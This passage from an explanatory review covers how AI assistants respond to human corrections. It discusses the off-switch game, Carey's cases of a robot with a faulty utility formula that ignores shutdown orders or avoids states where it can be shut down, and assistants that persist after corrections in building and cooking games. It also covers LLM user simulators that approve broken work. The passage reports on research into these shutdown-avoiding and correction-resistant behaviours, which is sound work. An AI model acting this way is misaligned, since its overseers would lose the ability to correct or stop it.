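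Milli and colleagues found a similar dependence for spoken orders in their simulations. A robot with missing features obeys less than it should, and a robot with irrelevant extra features obeys more, so when a designer is unsure which features to include, including too many harms obedience less than including too few. They also proposed a test for missing features in a robot that adopts whichever goal best explains the orders so far. Such a robot should follow nearly every first order, so if it would refuse one, it probably lacks a feature and should be more obedient.

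Features might also disappear after deployment. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent able to modify itself could discard concepts that seem redundant for its reward, such as consent or harm. The agent would then treat later corrections about those concepts as noise or isolated exceptions. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not claim to have found this in deployed systems.

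### Why an uncertain robot lets people stop it

An interruption gives an assistant even less information than a push, so the assistant's response depends heavily on its model of the person. In the off-switch game from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot can act, switch itself off or wait for the person's decision. The game provides a way to measure how much a good model contributes. Let U be the value of the robot's plan to the person, and let switching off be worth 0.

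Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows a plan of value U. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between waiting and its next best option:

Δ = E[ π(U) · U ] − max( E[U], 0 ).

Suppose the person is perfectly rational and the plan is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.2 on average and waiting is worth 0.6, so Δ is 0.4. If the robot is 90 percent sure the plan is good, Δ falls to 0.1, and if it is certain, Δ is zero.

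The person's decision must also depend on U. If the person pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing about the plan from the press, and waiting could never beat the better of the other two options. For people who sometimes err, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated Δ by assuming that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this assumption and shows that, for any belief and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

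### How a wrong model removes the reason

The robot calculates Δ from its beliefs about the plan and about the person, and either set of beliefs can be wrong. In an invented example, the plan is good 60 percent of the time, and the person judges it correctly 95 percent of the time, whether it is good or bad.

| What the robot assumes | Expects from acting | Expects from waiting | Choice | Actual average |
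|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct figures | 0.20 | 0.55 | waits | 0.55 |
| The plan is good 98 percent of the time | 0.96 | 0.93 | acts | 0.20 |
| The person is right only 55 percent of the time | 0.20 | 0.15 | acts | 0.20 |

The prior is wrong in the second row, and the human model is wrong in the third. Both robots choose correctly by their own calculations, but the person loses 0.35 on average in each case. The reverse mistake does less harm here. If the person were right only 55 percent of the time and the robot assumed 95 percent, the robot would wait and earn 0.15 instead of 0.20.

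Carey built a more extreme case around a programming error. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The robot has the right formula in 90 percent of games, but in the rest the formula has a plus sign in place of the minus, and the robot doesn't allow for the possibility of this error. When θ is 1, the faulty robot values the risky action at 54, although its true value to the person is −50.

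The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In 5 percent of games, the robot has the wrong formula and θ = 1, and these games lower the average by 2.5. The other games earn at most 2 each, so the average is negative however well the person plays.

An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. In Carey's second game, the person can order a shutdown after the robot has moved towards the risky outcome. The robot treats the order as evidence about θ, as an assistant in an assistance game should. But by its formula, carrying on is worth 2 or 54 and shutting down is worth 0, so it carries on whatever it believes about θ. Earlier theorems about obedience in such games assumed that the robot's belief about θ is correct, and in this game more evidence does not bring the robot closer to the truth.

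A robot with hard-coded shutdown does better. The person first orders the safe action, then orders a shutdown if the robot ignores the order. This earns 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The gain disappears if the robot can avoid the states in which the person can shut it down, because avoiding them scores higher under the faulty formula.

Carey tried to remove that motive with rewards. If the reward for shutting down is large, the robot shuts down even when its formula is right, and the person gets nothing. Another option, called utility indifference, is to make that reward equal to the reward the robot expected from continuing. In the simple version Carey tested, the robot avoids shutdown if doing so brings even a tiny benefit, and accepts it if avoiding it has a tiny drawback. Being able to reuse the switch's parts for something else would be such a benefit.

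A trial period can also fail to reveal that the model is wrong. Milli and colleagues proposed that the robot follow orders for a fixed number of steps, check whether its model predicts them, and defer permanently if the model fails. In Carey's counterexample, the robot's model treats two different actions as one. The person always picks the better of the two, the robot counts every prediction as correct, and once the trial ends it always performs the worse one. If the better action is shutting down, the robot never shuts down after the trial.

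One fair objection is that a sign error could ruin almost any design, and that a robot with a broad enough set of hypotheses would have considered the right formula too. Carey answers that reasoning over every possible world and value function is intractable, so real systems will use approximations, all of which would have to be free of serious errors. A shutdown mechanism is meant for cases where something else has failed, so Carey would have it depend on one small, verified module, which the robot has no incentive to remove and a slight incentive to keep. Carey thinks such a system could probably fit within an assistance game.

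Making the robot more uncertain in every situation can make it less useful. In the calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports. Uncertainty beyond that point makes it more willing to wait but less valuable to the person, and the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

Even if the robot's beliefs are right, the result also depends on the game lasting one round and on the person being able to reject a plan only by ordering the robot to switch off. Over ten rounds, a robot told to switch off after proposing plan A learns that A is bad, but plan B may still be worth something. The robot therefore does better to stay on despite the order, do nothing for a moment and then propose B. If the person can also say "not this plan, but stay on", an order to switch off implies that no later plan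 is worth having, and the robot has no reason to ignore it.

The original game also has no penalty for asking. Suppose each question lowers the payoff by 0.1 because answering takes the person's time and attention, and the robot is 97 percent sure that a plan worth +1 or −1 is good. Asking a perfectly rational person then yields 0.87 on average, while acting at once yields 0.94. A robot that accounts for the person's time will therefore sometimes act without asking, and the person can then correct it only after it has started.

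### Leaving the set of goals open

If a fixed list of goals causes the trouble, an obvious response is to let the assistant extend it. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single fixed θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change during an episode. The reward is the number of active goals that the current state satisfies. A shopper may start by wanting cake ingredients, narrow the goal to a vanilla cake for 12 people and then rule out dairy, a requirement the designer didn't have to anticipate.

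GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue) uses a language model to propose sets of goals in plain words after each exchange, remove unlikely sets and rank the rest. One version prompts the model for the most likely set. The other has the model pick which of two sets better fits the conversation, over a series of pairs. A win counts as two points for a set, a loss as two points against it, and a tie as one point for both sets or against both. The method uses these points to estimate how often a set would win and how uncertain that estimate is. It acts on a set only if the estimated win rate is at least 85 percent and the variance is at most 2 percent.

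Under these rules, a set qualifies with three wins and no losses, but it needs eight wins if it has lost once. If the points carry over from one exchange to the next, a set with eight wins and no losses would still qualify after its first loss, so the agent could keep acting on a goal that the latest remark had contradicted.

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping with ten invented customers and on a simulated household robot with four. GPT-4o-mini simulated the customers, and two other small OpenAI models ran the agent. The comparison agent chose its actions based on the full conversation, without tracking goals. They ran each combination six times per customer, and a language model scored the results.

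| Agent | Groceries, GPT-4.1-mini | Groceries, o4-mini | Robot, GPT-4.1-mini | Robot, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation only | 75.5% | 78.3% | 31.5% | 44.6% |
| GOOD, pairwise comparison | 80.4% | 82.7% | 66.4% | 69.2% |
| GOOD, simple prompt | 84.1% | 78.3% | 54.0% | 66.8% |

Human raters judged some of the GPT-4.1-mini runs and also preferred GOOD, but they saw a smaller gap in the robot tasks, with 63 percent for pairwise comparison and 44 percent for the agent without goal tracking. The robot runs took 14 to 54 minutes with GOOD and about four minutes without it. Much of the gain in the robot runs seems to come from staying on task, since the agent without goal tracking often got stuck repeating questions or useless actions.

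An open list of goals still has the problem that Bobu and colleagues found with correlated features, and may make it worse. They warn that the richer the set of goals, the more likely some wrong goal will explain any single input well. A robot with two features can at least detect a push that fits neither, but a language model can nearly always come up with a goal that fits the last remark. It may therefore take several different corrections to show that the model has misunderstood.

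Ma and colleagues did not test corrections. Their simulated customers could speak only when the agent started a dialogue, and could not interrupt it or reverse its actions. The "undo" in the robot tasks is the agent's own procedure for resetting the simulation after a failed action. One of the five parts of the robot score is called responsiveness to feedback, but it measures whether the agent interacts with the person, which an agent can do without changing its behavior. Their plans for future work include letting people correct the listed goals directly.

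## Why does training with simulated people who never correct hide the fault?

The robots in the last section used models of people that a designer had written as formulas. An assistant can also learn about people by practising, but practice takes millions of steps, so a program usually simulates the person. If that program never corrects the assistant, training doesn't determine how the assistant responds to corrections, and testing with the same program won't show how it responds.

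### How a silent partner hides the fault

Suppose the program builds its own part of a house and leaves every block the assistant places alone, right or wrong. Three things follow.

1. Histories containing a correction never occur in training. Training maximises the expected return J, which weights each history by how often it comes up, so a history that never comes up counts for nothing. Take two assistants that differ only in what they do after a correction: one removes the surplus row and the other puts the broken block back. Their J is identical, and training has no basis for preferring either.
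2. The assistant's goal predictor never learns what a correction means. Training adjusts the predictor to give the true goal a high probability after each history it encounters. If no partner ever breaks a block in the fourth row, nothing links that event to a wall of three rows.
3. A test with the same program measures J again. The houses may be new, but the histories still contain no corrections, so the two assistants get the same score.

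If the human model gives a break zero probability under every goal, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, so exact calculation gives no answer either. A neural network will always output something, but its output for such a history depends on what it learned from other histories, and may happen to be right. For example, people in the building game also break blocks of earth to dig foundations, and a network that has learned to expect air where the person digs might also expect air where the person breaks a wall. The argument therefore shows only that training leaves the response open, not that the assistant will persist.

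There is still some reason to expect persistence. After an undo, as in the wall example, the situation is the same as when the assistant first acted, except for the history. A network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so it will probably choose the same action again unless training has taught it that this small difference matters.

### The building game and AssistanceZero

The wall-building assistant comes from the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, which Laidlaw and colleagues designed for such experiments. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions. The game has more than 20,000 actions, mostly because placing a block requires choosing a position and a block type, but only a few are possible at any moment. The hidden goals are houses that people built for an earlier project, with separate sets for training and testing. An episode lasts up to 1,500 steps.

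The game's +1 and −1 scores measure changes in the edit distance, the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current grid into the goal house. Breaking a wrong block therefore scores the same as placing a right one.

For each position, the assistant's network receives the current block and the player who last placed or broke a block there. When a person breaks one of the assistant's blocks, the position becomes empty but records that person as the last to change it. The network also has memory layers, and in a test without them, the assistant's contribution fell from 25.2 percent of the house to −0.6 percent, meaning it did slightly more harm than good. The record and the memory only make a correction visible to the network, which still has to learn how to respond.

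Their training method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by simulating possible continuations. AlphaZero can do this because it knows the rules and the score. In the building game, the score depends on the hidden house and the next state depends partly on the person, so the assistant has to predict both. Its network makes four predictions from the history:

- **Policy:** which of its own actions look promising.
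- **Value:** how much reward the rest of the episode will bring.
- **Goal:** how likely each block type is at each position in the finished house.
- **Human action:** what the person will do next.

A tree search combines them. At each history h, it selects the assistant action a with the highest value of

Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / ( 1 + N(h, a) ).

Q is the average return the search has found for that action, π is the policy prediction, and c is a constant. N(h) is the number of simulations that have already chosen an action at h, and N(h, a) is how many of them chose a. The first term favours actions with high average returns, and the second favours promising actions that the search has rarely tried. The search then draws a human action from the predicted probabilities and scores both actions against the predicted house. It continues until it reaches a history it has not visited,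 where it uses the value prediction to estimate the return from the rest of the episode. During training, it runs 100 such simulations per move, and the assistant favours the actions that the search tried most often.

After each round of play, training moves the policy prediction towards the search's choices and the value prediction towards the reward obtained. It also moves the goal prediction towards the true house and the human-action prediction towards the human model's actions.

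Training with a partner who never corrects therefore affects the assistant's planning as well as its beliefs. If the network gives a correction a probability of 1 in 1,000, only about one in ten searches of 100 simulations will simulate a correction as the person's first reply. The assistant then has little reason to place one block it is unsure about and wait for a reaction before building the whole row.

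The human model also has to correct often enough for the network to learn from it. Training ran for 500 rounds, each with 64 steps in 256 parallel games, or about 8.2 million steps. A human model that corrects once in 1,000 steps would provide about 8,000 examples, and one that corrects once in a million steps only about eight. The network trains only on the latest 16 rounds, so as the assistant makes fewer mistakes, the network has fewer corrections to learn from, even if the human model would still correct a mistake.

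An assistant that does nothing receives no corrections. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard learning method that does not predict the goal separately. Building usually lost points early in training, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Their best PPO version contributed 7 percent of the house, compared with 27 percent for AssistanceZero with the same human model.

### Eight human models

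Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight programs that could play the person. Two of them maximise reward. The researchers trained one with PPO, with some randomness to approximate the Boltzmann model, and the other with AlphaZero. Both learned to build houses alone.

Three models imitate recordings of five people building houses. In nine of the 18 episodes the person built alone, and in the other nine an experienced Minecraft player assisted but couldn't see the goal or talk to the builder. One model learned from the solo episodes, one from the assisted episodes and one from all 18. The last three models each combine one of these imitators with a tree search, using a method called piKL, to favour moves that are both humanlike and rewarding.

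The researchers used cross-entropy to measure how well a model predicts people. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action the person took, so a lower value means better predictions.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, people alone | Cross-entropy, people with an assistant | House built alone in 5 minutes | House built alone in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
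| Reward maximiser, PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward maximiser, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitator, solo episodes | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| Imitator, assisted episodes | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| Imitator, all episodes | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitator with planning, solo | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
| Imitator with planning, assisted | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
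| Imitator with planning, all | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 95% |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a score of 1.89 means the best imitator typically gave the person's actual move a probability of 15 percent. The figure is 0.1 percent for the AlphaZero model and about 1 in 200,000 for the PPO model. Guessing evenly among 20,000 actions would score about 9.9, so the PPO model predicts people worse than random guessing. The imitators predict single moves well but build slowly, probably because small errors accumulate. Adding planning brings their speed close to that of real people.

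A model can have a low cross-entropy without making corrections as people do. Suppose one human action in 100 is a correction, and a model gives corrections a probability 1,000 times too low. Its cross-entropy rises by only 0.01 · ln 1,000, or 0.07. That is less than the 0.09 gap between the solo and assisted imitators when they predict people who have an assistant.

The recordings limit what the imitators can learn about correcting. In a solo episode, people can undo only their own errors. The assisted episodes can include corrections of another player's errors, but that player was an expert human, whose errors may be quite different from those of a half-trained program. Laidlaw and colleagues do not report how many corrections the nine assisted episodes contain.

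Planning can lead a model to make corrections even if its recordings contain none, because removing a surplus block earns a point. However, the planning models search as if the other player will do nothing. The search therefore doesn't favor breaking one block and leaving the rest of the row for the assistant, so these models act more like a person who just builds than one who acts to inform. The researchers also gave every possible action some probability in these models, so a correction was never impossible during training.

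### Testing assistants with other human models

Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of eight human models, then tested every assistant with all eight models for 100 episodes per pairing. They measured how much of the house each pair finished and how many blocks the human model placed or broke. Most assistants saved the human model some work without reducing the share of the house completed. Assistants trained with the planning models did best, and those trained with the two reward maximisers did worst.

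Testing an assistant with a different human model from the one used in training can expose faults that testing with the same model hides, but only if the new model does something the old one didn't. If none of the eight human models ever broke a block placed by the assistant, all 64 pairings of training and test models would miss the same fault.

These tests do not isolate the effect of corrections. The human models also differ in speed, skill and how closely they resemble people, and Laidlaw and colleagues do not measure how often each one corrected the assistant or what the assistant did next. The planning models did best as a group, and that group includes one trained on recordings without an assistant. A human model trained on such data can therefore still be useful for training an assistant.

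For the rest of their experiments, the researchers used the assistant trained with the planning model that had learned from all 18 episodes. With that same model simulating the person, the pair completed 92.6 percent of the house, and the human model needed 179 place and break actions instead of the 245 it needed alone. Because training and testing used the same human model, this test would not reveal that the assistant failed to respond to corrections if the model rarely made any. The study with 16 people doesn't have this limitation.

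### Partners that correct too well

The reward maximisers have a reason to correct mistakes, since breaking a wrong block earns them a point, but the assistants trained with them were the worst. A human model that corrects can therefore still be a poor training partner. Laidlaw and colleagues see the result as evidence against modelling people as rational or Boltzmann-rational. Speed may also matter, because the reward maximisers finish about 80 percent of a house alone in three minutes, compared with 25 percent for real people, which leaves an assistant much less time to help.

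A partner that corrects almost every mistake immediately also teaches the assistant that silence means approval. The table shows this with invented numbers. The assistant has placed a block in the fourth row and initially believes with probability 0.8 that it belongs there. The partner then has one step to break the block.

| What the modelled person does | Belief after a break | Belief after no break |
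|---|---|---|
| Never breaks the block | undefined | 0.80 |
| Breaks it 1% of the time, wanted or not | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Breaks 20% of unwanted and 1% of wanted blocks | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Breaks 99% of unwanted and 1% of wanted blocks | 0.04 | 0.997 |

Now suppose a real person is busy elsewhere and breaks the block one step late. If the assistant learned from the nearly perfect corrector in the bottom row, its belief first rises to 0.997 and then falls back to 0.80, so it puts the block back. If it learned from the occasional corrector in the row above, its belief falls to 0.20 and it leaves the block off. (Both calculations assume that the modelled person has the same chance of breaking the block at each step.)

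The nearly perfect corrector would also hide this problem in a matched test, because it almost never corrects late. It is unknown whether this contributed to the reward maximisers' poor results. Neither had an assistant while it was learning to build, and no one measured how promptly they corrected one afterwards.

### Human models in Overcooked

Much of the research on human-AI cooperation uses a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and serve soup in a cramped kitchen. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained models to imitate human players, using recordings of pairs of people, and then used these models as partners for an agent. The game has no undo action, so a cook can object to a partner's route only by blocking it or taking a different one.

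These imitators respond to the current scene and do not adapt to their partner over time. If one is stuck in the same place for three or more steps, it makes a random move. The researchers added this rule because the imitators sometimes walked into each other endlessly, and they saw no other significant effect on the imitators' behaviour. But the rule also means that a blocked partner will eventually move away, so an agent in training can benefit from staying where it is.

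In the game, the agent trained with an imitator followed the human's choice of route when carrying onions, but when carrying a plate to collect soup, it kept trying to take the shorter path even with a person in the way. Agents trained only with copies of themselves kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Carroll and colleagues call their explanations of these behaviours speculative, and they did not test whether the random-move rule contributed.

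For their simulated tests, Carroll and colleagues used a second imitator, built the same way from the other half of the recordings. It had the same rule and was just as unable to adapt, so these tests could not show how an agent responds to a partner who keeps objecting. They did expose another fault, because an agent that planned its moves around the first imitator got stuck in loops with the second. Carroll and colleagues also tested the trained agents with 60 people. The agent trained with an imitator still did better overall than the self-trained agents, but by less than in simulation.

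The assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) doesn't predict the person's goal. It tries to maximise how much the person's actions influence what happens later. The paper tests it with a model from earlier work that imitates people playing Overcooked, and with a simulated person who walks towards a goal while the assistant moves obstacles. The paper describes no way for either simulated person to object to what the assistant does, and it includes no tests with real people. Without a goal predictor, the assistant can't draw the wrong conclusion about the goal from a correction. But it learns how the person's actions affect the future from episodes with these simulated people, who never correct it, so it doesn't learn what effect a correction would have.

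Simulated partners can also be too alike in what they want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of an agent trained with varied partners that all aim for high-scoring onion soup. When its partner collects only tomatoes, the agent keeps adding onions and produces mixed soups that are worth nothing. The partner's actions clearly show its preference, but the agent never trained with a partner that had it. The paper therefore recommends including partners with unusual preferences in training, even if those preferences lower the score.

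### Indirect evidence and the missing experiment

Training two assistants that differ only in whether the simulated person corrects them would test the mechanism directly. A limited literature search found no such experiment, so for now the claim rests on the mechanism itself and on indirect evidence.

Röder and Eppe (2022) used a similar design in *Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections*. They trained a simulated robot arm to follow instructions such as "reach the cuboid". In half of the episodes, if the arm went for the wrong object, a program playing the instructor could interrupt with a correction such as "sorry, the blue cuboid". The arm learned to respond, although corrections such as "not the red one" were slightly harder to learn.

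In the task of pushing one of three objects, the success rate took millions of steps to rise above the level an agent would reach by solving only the episodes without corrections. If those had been the only episodes, an agent at that level would have looked fully trained. But Röder and Eppe did not train a second agent without corrections, so their experiment shows that a robot can learn from corrections in training, not what happens if it never receives any.

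The closest evidence from people comes from Woodward, Finn and Hausman's *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019). They trained an assistant together with an artificial partner in a fruit-collecting game. Only the partner knew whether to collect lemons or plums, and the assistant had to work it out from the partner's movements. Ten people then took the partner's place and each played 20 games with the assistant.

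In 12 percent of these games, the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout. The average score was 4.2 with people and 4.6 with the artificial partner. Excluding the wrong-fruit games raised the score with people to 4.7, so those games account for the whole gap. Woodward and colleagues attribute the errors to the assistant adapting too closely to its training partner, and note that it can learn only from behaviours that emerged in training. However, each game lasted only ten steps, and collected fruit could not be put back. The study also doesn't report whether people tried to redirect the assistant, so these games can't be counted as persistence after a correction.

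Chat assistants similarly depend on their training partner. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that assistants trained with a role-playing language model were competitive only when that same model played the user. Earlier studies had tested their assistants with the same simulated user they were trained with.

An imperfect human model can still be useful. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant trained with simulated users learned strategies that carried over to real people, even though their patience followed a pattern the simulation was not designed to capture. Training for corrections mainly requires a human model that makes them in roughly the situations where people do.

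Researchers can check this before training. *TellOnce* (2026) compared a simulated user of coding agents with records from five AI researchers, using 357 moments when they had corrected the agent and 433 similar moments when they had not. The simulated user stayed silent at 94 percent of the moments without a correction. Its F1 score for deciding when to correct, which penalises both missed and unnecessary corrections, was 0.906 out of 1. It was less accurate about the content of corrections, identifying the preference behind the researcher's correction in only 67 percent of cases.

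The missing experiment could be run in the building game, which already records who last changed each position. Researchers could train one assistant with the planning model and another with a copy that cannot break the assistant's blocks. The copy would also leave more wrong blocks standing, so a third assistant should train with the same copy while the game removes wrong blocks about as often as the original model would. If the mechanism is right, both assistants trained with the copy should do well when the copy plays the person, but they should put back more of the blocks that the original model removes than the first assistant does.

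## Do language models playing users correct an assistant as people do?

Developers of conversational assistants usually prompt a language model to play the user. Unlike the silent partner in the last section, this simulated user can tell the assistant that it is wrong. It is useful for training and testing how an assistant responds to corrections if it objects when a person would and for the same reasons.

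### How simulated users are prompted

In τ-bench, a widely used test, the assistant is a customer service agent for an airline or a shop, and a simulated user plays the customer. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) describes the customer's prompt, which assigns a goal and tells the model to reveal information gradually without inventing any. The prompt also tells the model to end the conversation only once the goal is met, so the simulated customer can't abandon the goal partway through.

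*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) compares three simulated users of coding agents: one prompted from a recorded session, one that reveals requirements in a fixed order, and one that receives a list of goals and a plain instruction to reply as the user. All three write one reply after each agent turn, so they can correct the agent in words but cannot interrupt it while it works.

A simulated user may also know more than a real one. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026), the simulator receives a correct reference solution and the user's full intent. *SWE-Touch* (2026) instead prompts the model to play someone who has made an incorrect edit to the code, believes it is right, and responds if the agent questions or reverts it.

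For training, a developer runs many such conversations, scores them, and adjusts the assistant towards the replies that scored well.

### An easier customer

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. Both the people and the simulated users dealt with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of people each covered all the tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ.

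Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100:

- **Communication style:** features such as length and politeness.
- **Information pattern:** how much the user reveals and how early.
- **Clarification:** hedging, questions and phrases such as "are you sure?"
- **Error reaction:** emotional language, accusations and changes of plan.
- **Outcome calibration:** how closely the agent's success rate matches its success rate with people, on tasks of similar difficulty.
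- **Evaluation:** how closely the user's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

The first four scores compare how often each feature occurs. If M is the simulator's value for a feature and H is the human value, the score for that feature is

100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its turns and people in 15.3 percent, which gives a score of 48.

People scored 92.7 when compared with other people, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Simulated users tended to give complete information early and to suggest an alternative when something went wrong. GPT-4o changed its plan in 19.1 percent of turns, compared with 8.4 percent for people. The agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated users. All the simulated users were easier to serve than people except four models fine-tuned to imitate users, which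 had trouble following the role-play instructions.

Simulated users also rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings exceeded people's by 18 percent of the scale for overall performance and by 55 percent of the scale for human-likeness. But it was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the agent had completed the task.

In one airline task, a person rejected a booking by saying "No" and repeating "Wrong reservation". When GPT-4o played the customer, the agent pointed out that the same booking was for a Seattle–Dallas trip, not the New York–Chicago trip the customer had asked about. GPT-4o apologised, said it wasn't sure which booking was right, and told the agent to add three bags to the Seattle–Dallas one.

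The researchers chose this example to illustrate a pattern, and their index can't show how common the pattern is. They counted error reactions across all of a user's turns without checking whether the agent had just made an error. The index therefore measures how often users sound annoyed or change their plans, but not whether they object to a particular mistake.

Asking for more objections didn't fix the simulator. On 50 tasks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to push back and to show frustration after errors, among other things. It became less polite, as intended, but it used emotional language less often and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

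Simulated users can make an agent look worse than it does with people, as well as better. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on 18 τ-bench shopping tasks, sorted by how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated user. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, but only 39.0 percent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60 percent of simulated runs. The average gap between simulated and human success rates across all difficulty levels was 15.1 percentage points. Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five runs of each, and an agent with a 30 percent success rate fails five times in a row about one time in six.

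The results also depend on which model plays the user and which people it represents. Across 115 shopping tasks, changing only the user model moved the agent's success rate from 67.0 to 75.9 percent. The average gap between simulated and real users was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. In the code-validation study, real users' final pass rate was between those of two simulated users.

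Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2 percent of the failures with people and 40.0 percent of those with simulated users. They attribute the difference to people's ambiguity, misunderstandings and partial compliance. An assistant tested only in simulation may therefore encounter too few unclear or mistaken corrections.

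### Praise for missing files

A simulated user can approve work that a person would send back. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, replayed real sessions in which people had asked agents to make things such as apps and designs. They extracted a profile of the user's goal, requirements and manner from each session, and gave it to a language model that could also see evidence of what the agent had produced.

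One real user asked for a YouTube channel package that included a logo and a banner. In two replays, the agents' image-generation tool failed. One agent drew both images in code and delivered the files. The other wrote prompts to paste into a different image generator and left the workspace empty. The simulated user called both packages "perfect".

In another replay, the profile specified an image in 8K resolution, but the simulated user accepted a much smaller one. The opposite problem appeared in a replay of a session about a video game overlay. The real user had complained that the display wasn't updating, while the simulated user named the programming mistake and told the agent how to fix it. These examples were also selected, but the model that played the user in the overlay replay included code in its messages about three and a half times as often as real users did.

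Common measures of simulator quality can miss simulated users' tendency to approve work too readily. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues told simulated users to accept broken work, the combined scores from three earlier evaluation methods ranked these users above unmodified ones. Their own method detected the change when every simulated user received the instruction, but when half or fewer received it, the method's population-level scores did no better than chance.

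One of their measures checks whether objections follow errors. It calculates how much more often users react negatively after an agent's error than after other turns, then compares this difference between simulated and real users. But the scoring is lenient. Suppose people react negatively 60 percent of the time after an error and 30 percent otherwise. A simulated user who reacts negatively 30 percent of the time in both cases ignores errors, but still scores 85 out of 100.

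### Comparing replies to the same message

Whole conversations are hard to compare because they soon diverge, and the person and the simulated user are then responding to different things. A cleaner method is to stop a real conversation partway, have a model write the user's next message, and compare it with what the person wrote.

Chen compared the messages that customers of a Chinese matchmaking service sent to an AI sales agent with those of simulated customers. Most of the real customers were considering the service for their adult children. Among customers who never bought, 25.1 percent of the real messages resisted the sale, compared with 13.5 percent of the simulated ones. Only 21.9 percent of the real messages weighed up the purchase, compared with 40.1 percent of the simulated ones. Where one parent had written "Busy", the simulated parent asked how much the service cost.

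Telling the model that it could be uninterested or impatient almost removed the average error. But the model then played eventual buyers as too reluctant, and the difference in error between buyers and non-buyers barely changed. Chen concludes that the model can act uninterested but can't identify which users should be uninterested.

That conclusion may rest on too strict a standard. Suppose that after a certain message, half of the customers say they are busy and never buy, while the other half ask the price and do buy. A perfect simulator would reproduce this even split, but it couldn't predict which half a given customer belonged to. It would therefore make the non-buyers too interested and the buyers too reluctant, which is the pattern Chen found with the new instruction. The original simulator's lack of resistance is stronger evidence because it appeared in both groups. All the labels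 came from language models, and the study covers a single service.

### Objecting to errors or to disagreement

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) applied the same method to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In 855 of the conversations analysed, the assistant challenged a position the user had stated, and in 922 it endorsed one. The user's next message counted as pushback if it doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on the user's position.

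Among people who replied, 20.5 percent pushed back after a challenge and 8.2 percent after an endorsement. The main simulator, a GPT model called Luna 6, pushed back 27.1 percent of the time in both cases. Its replies depended much more on whether the assistant's position was correct, as judged by another language model:

| Assistant's position | People who pushed back | Luna 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges the user, judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
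| Challenges the user, judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorses the user, judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorses the user, judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Luna 6 is therefore quite different from the silent partner in the last section. It objects more often than people do, so an assistant trained with it would be corrected often. But many of its objections come when the assistant has its facts wrong, even if the assistant has just agreed with the user.

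In one conversation, a person argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed. The real person then repeated the argument, while Luna 6, playing that person, explained why it was wrong. A language model reviewed 20 such conversations and found that Luna 6 had corrected the user's own claim in ten, while no real user had.

The result also depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, 21.2 percent of Luna 6's messages said the assistant had misread the request, often starting with "I meant", compared with 5.7 percent of people's messages. The reviewing model read 40 such messages, and about half were really insisting on the original request. If every message of this type counts as pushback, people and Luna 6 no longer differ overall in how their responses to a challenge compare with their responses to an endorsement. Luna 6 still objects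 much more often when the assistant's position is judged incorrect.

Other simulators gave different results:

| Simulator | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | People in the same conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol 6.1 | 33.8% | 25.6% | 19.7% / 7.9% |
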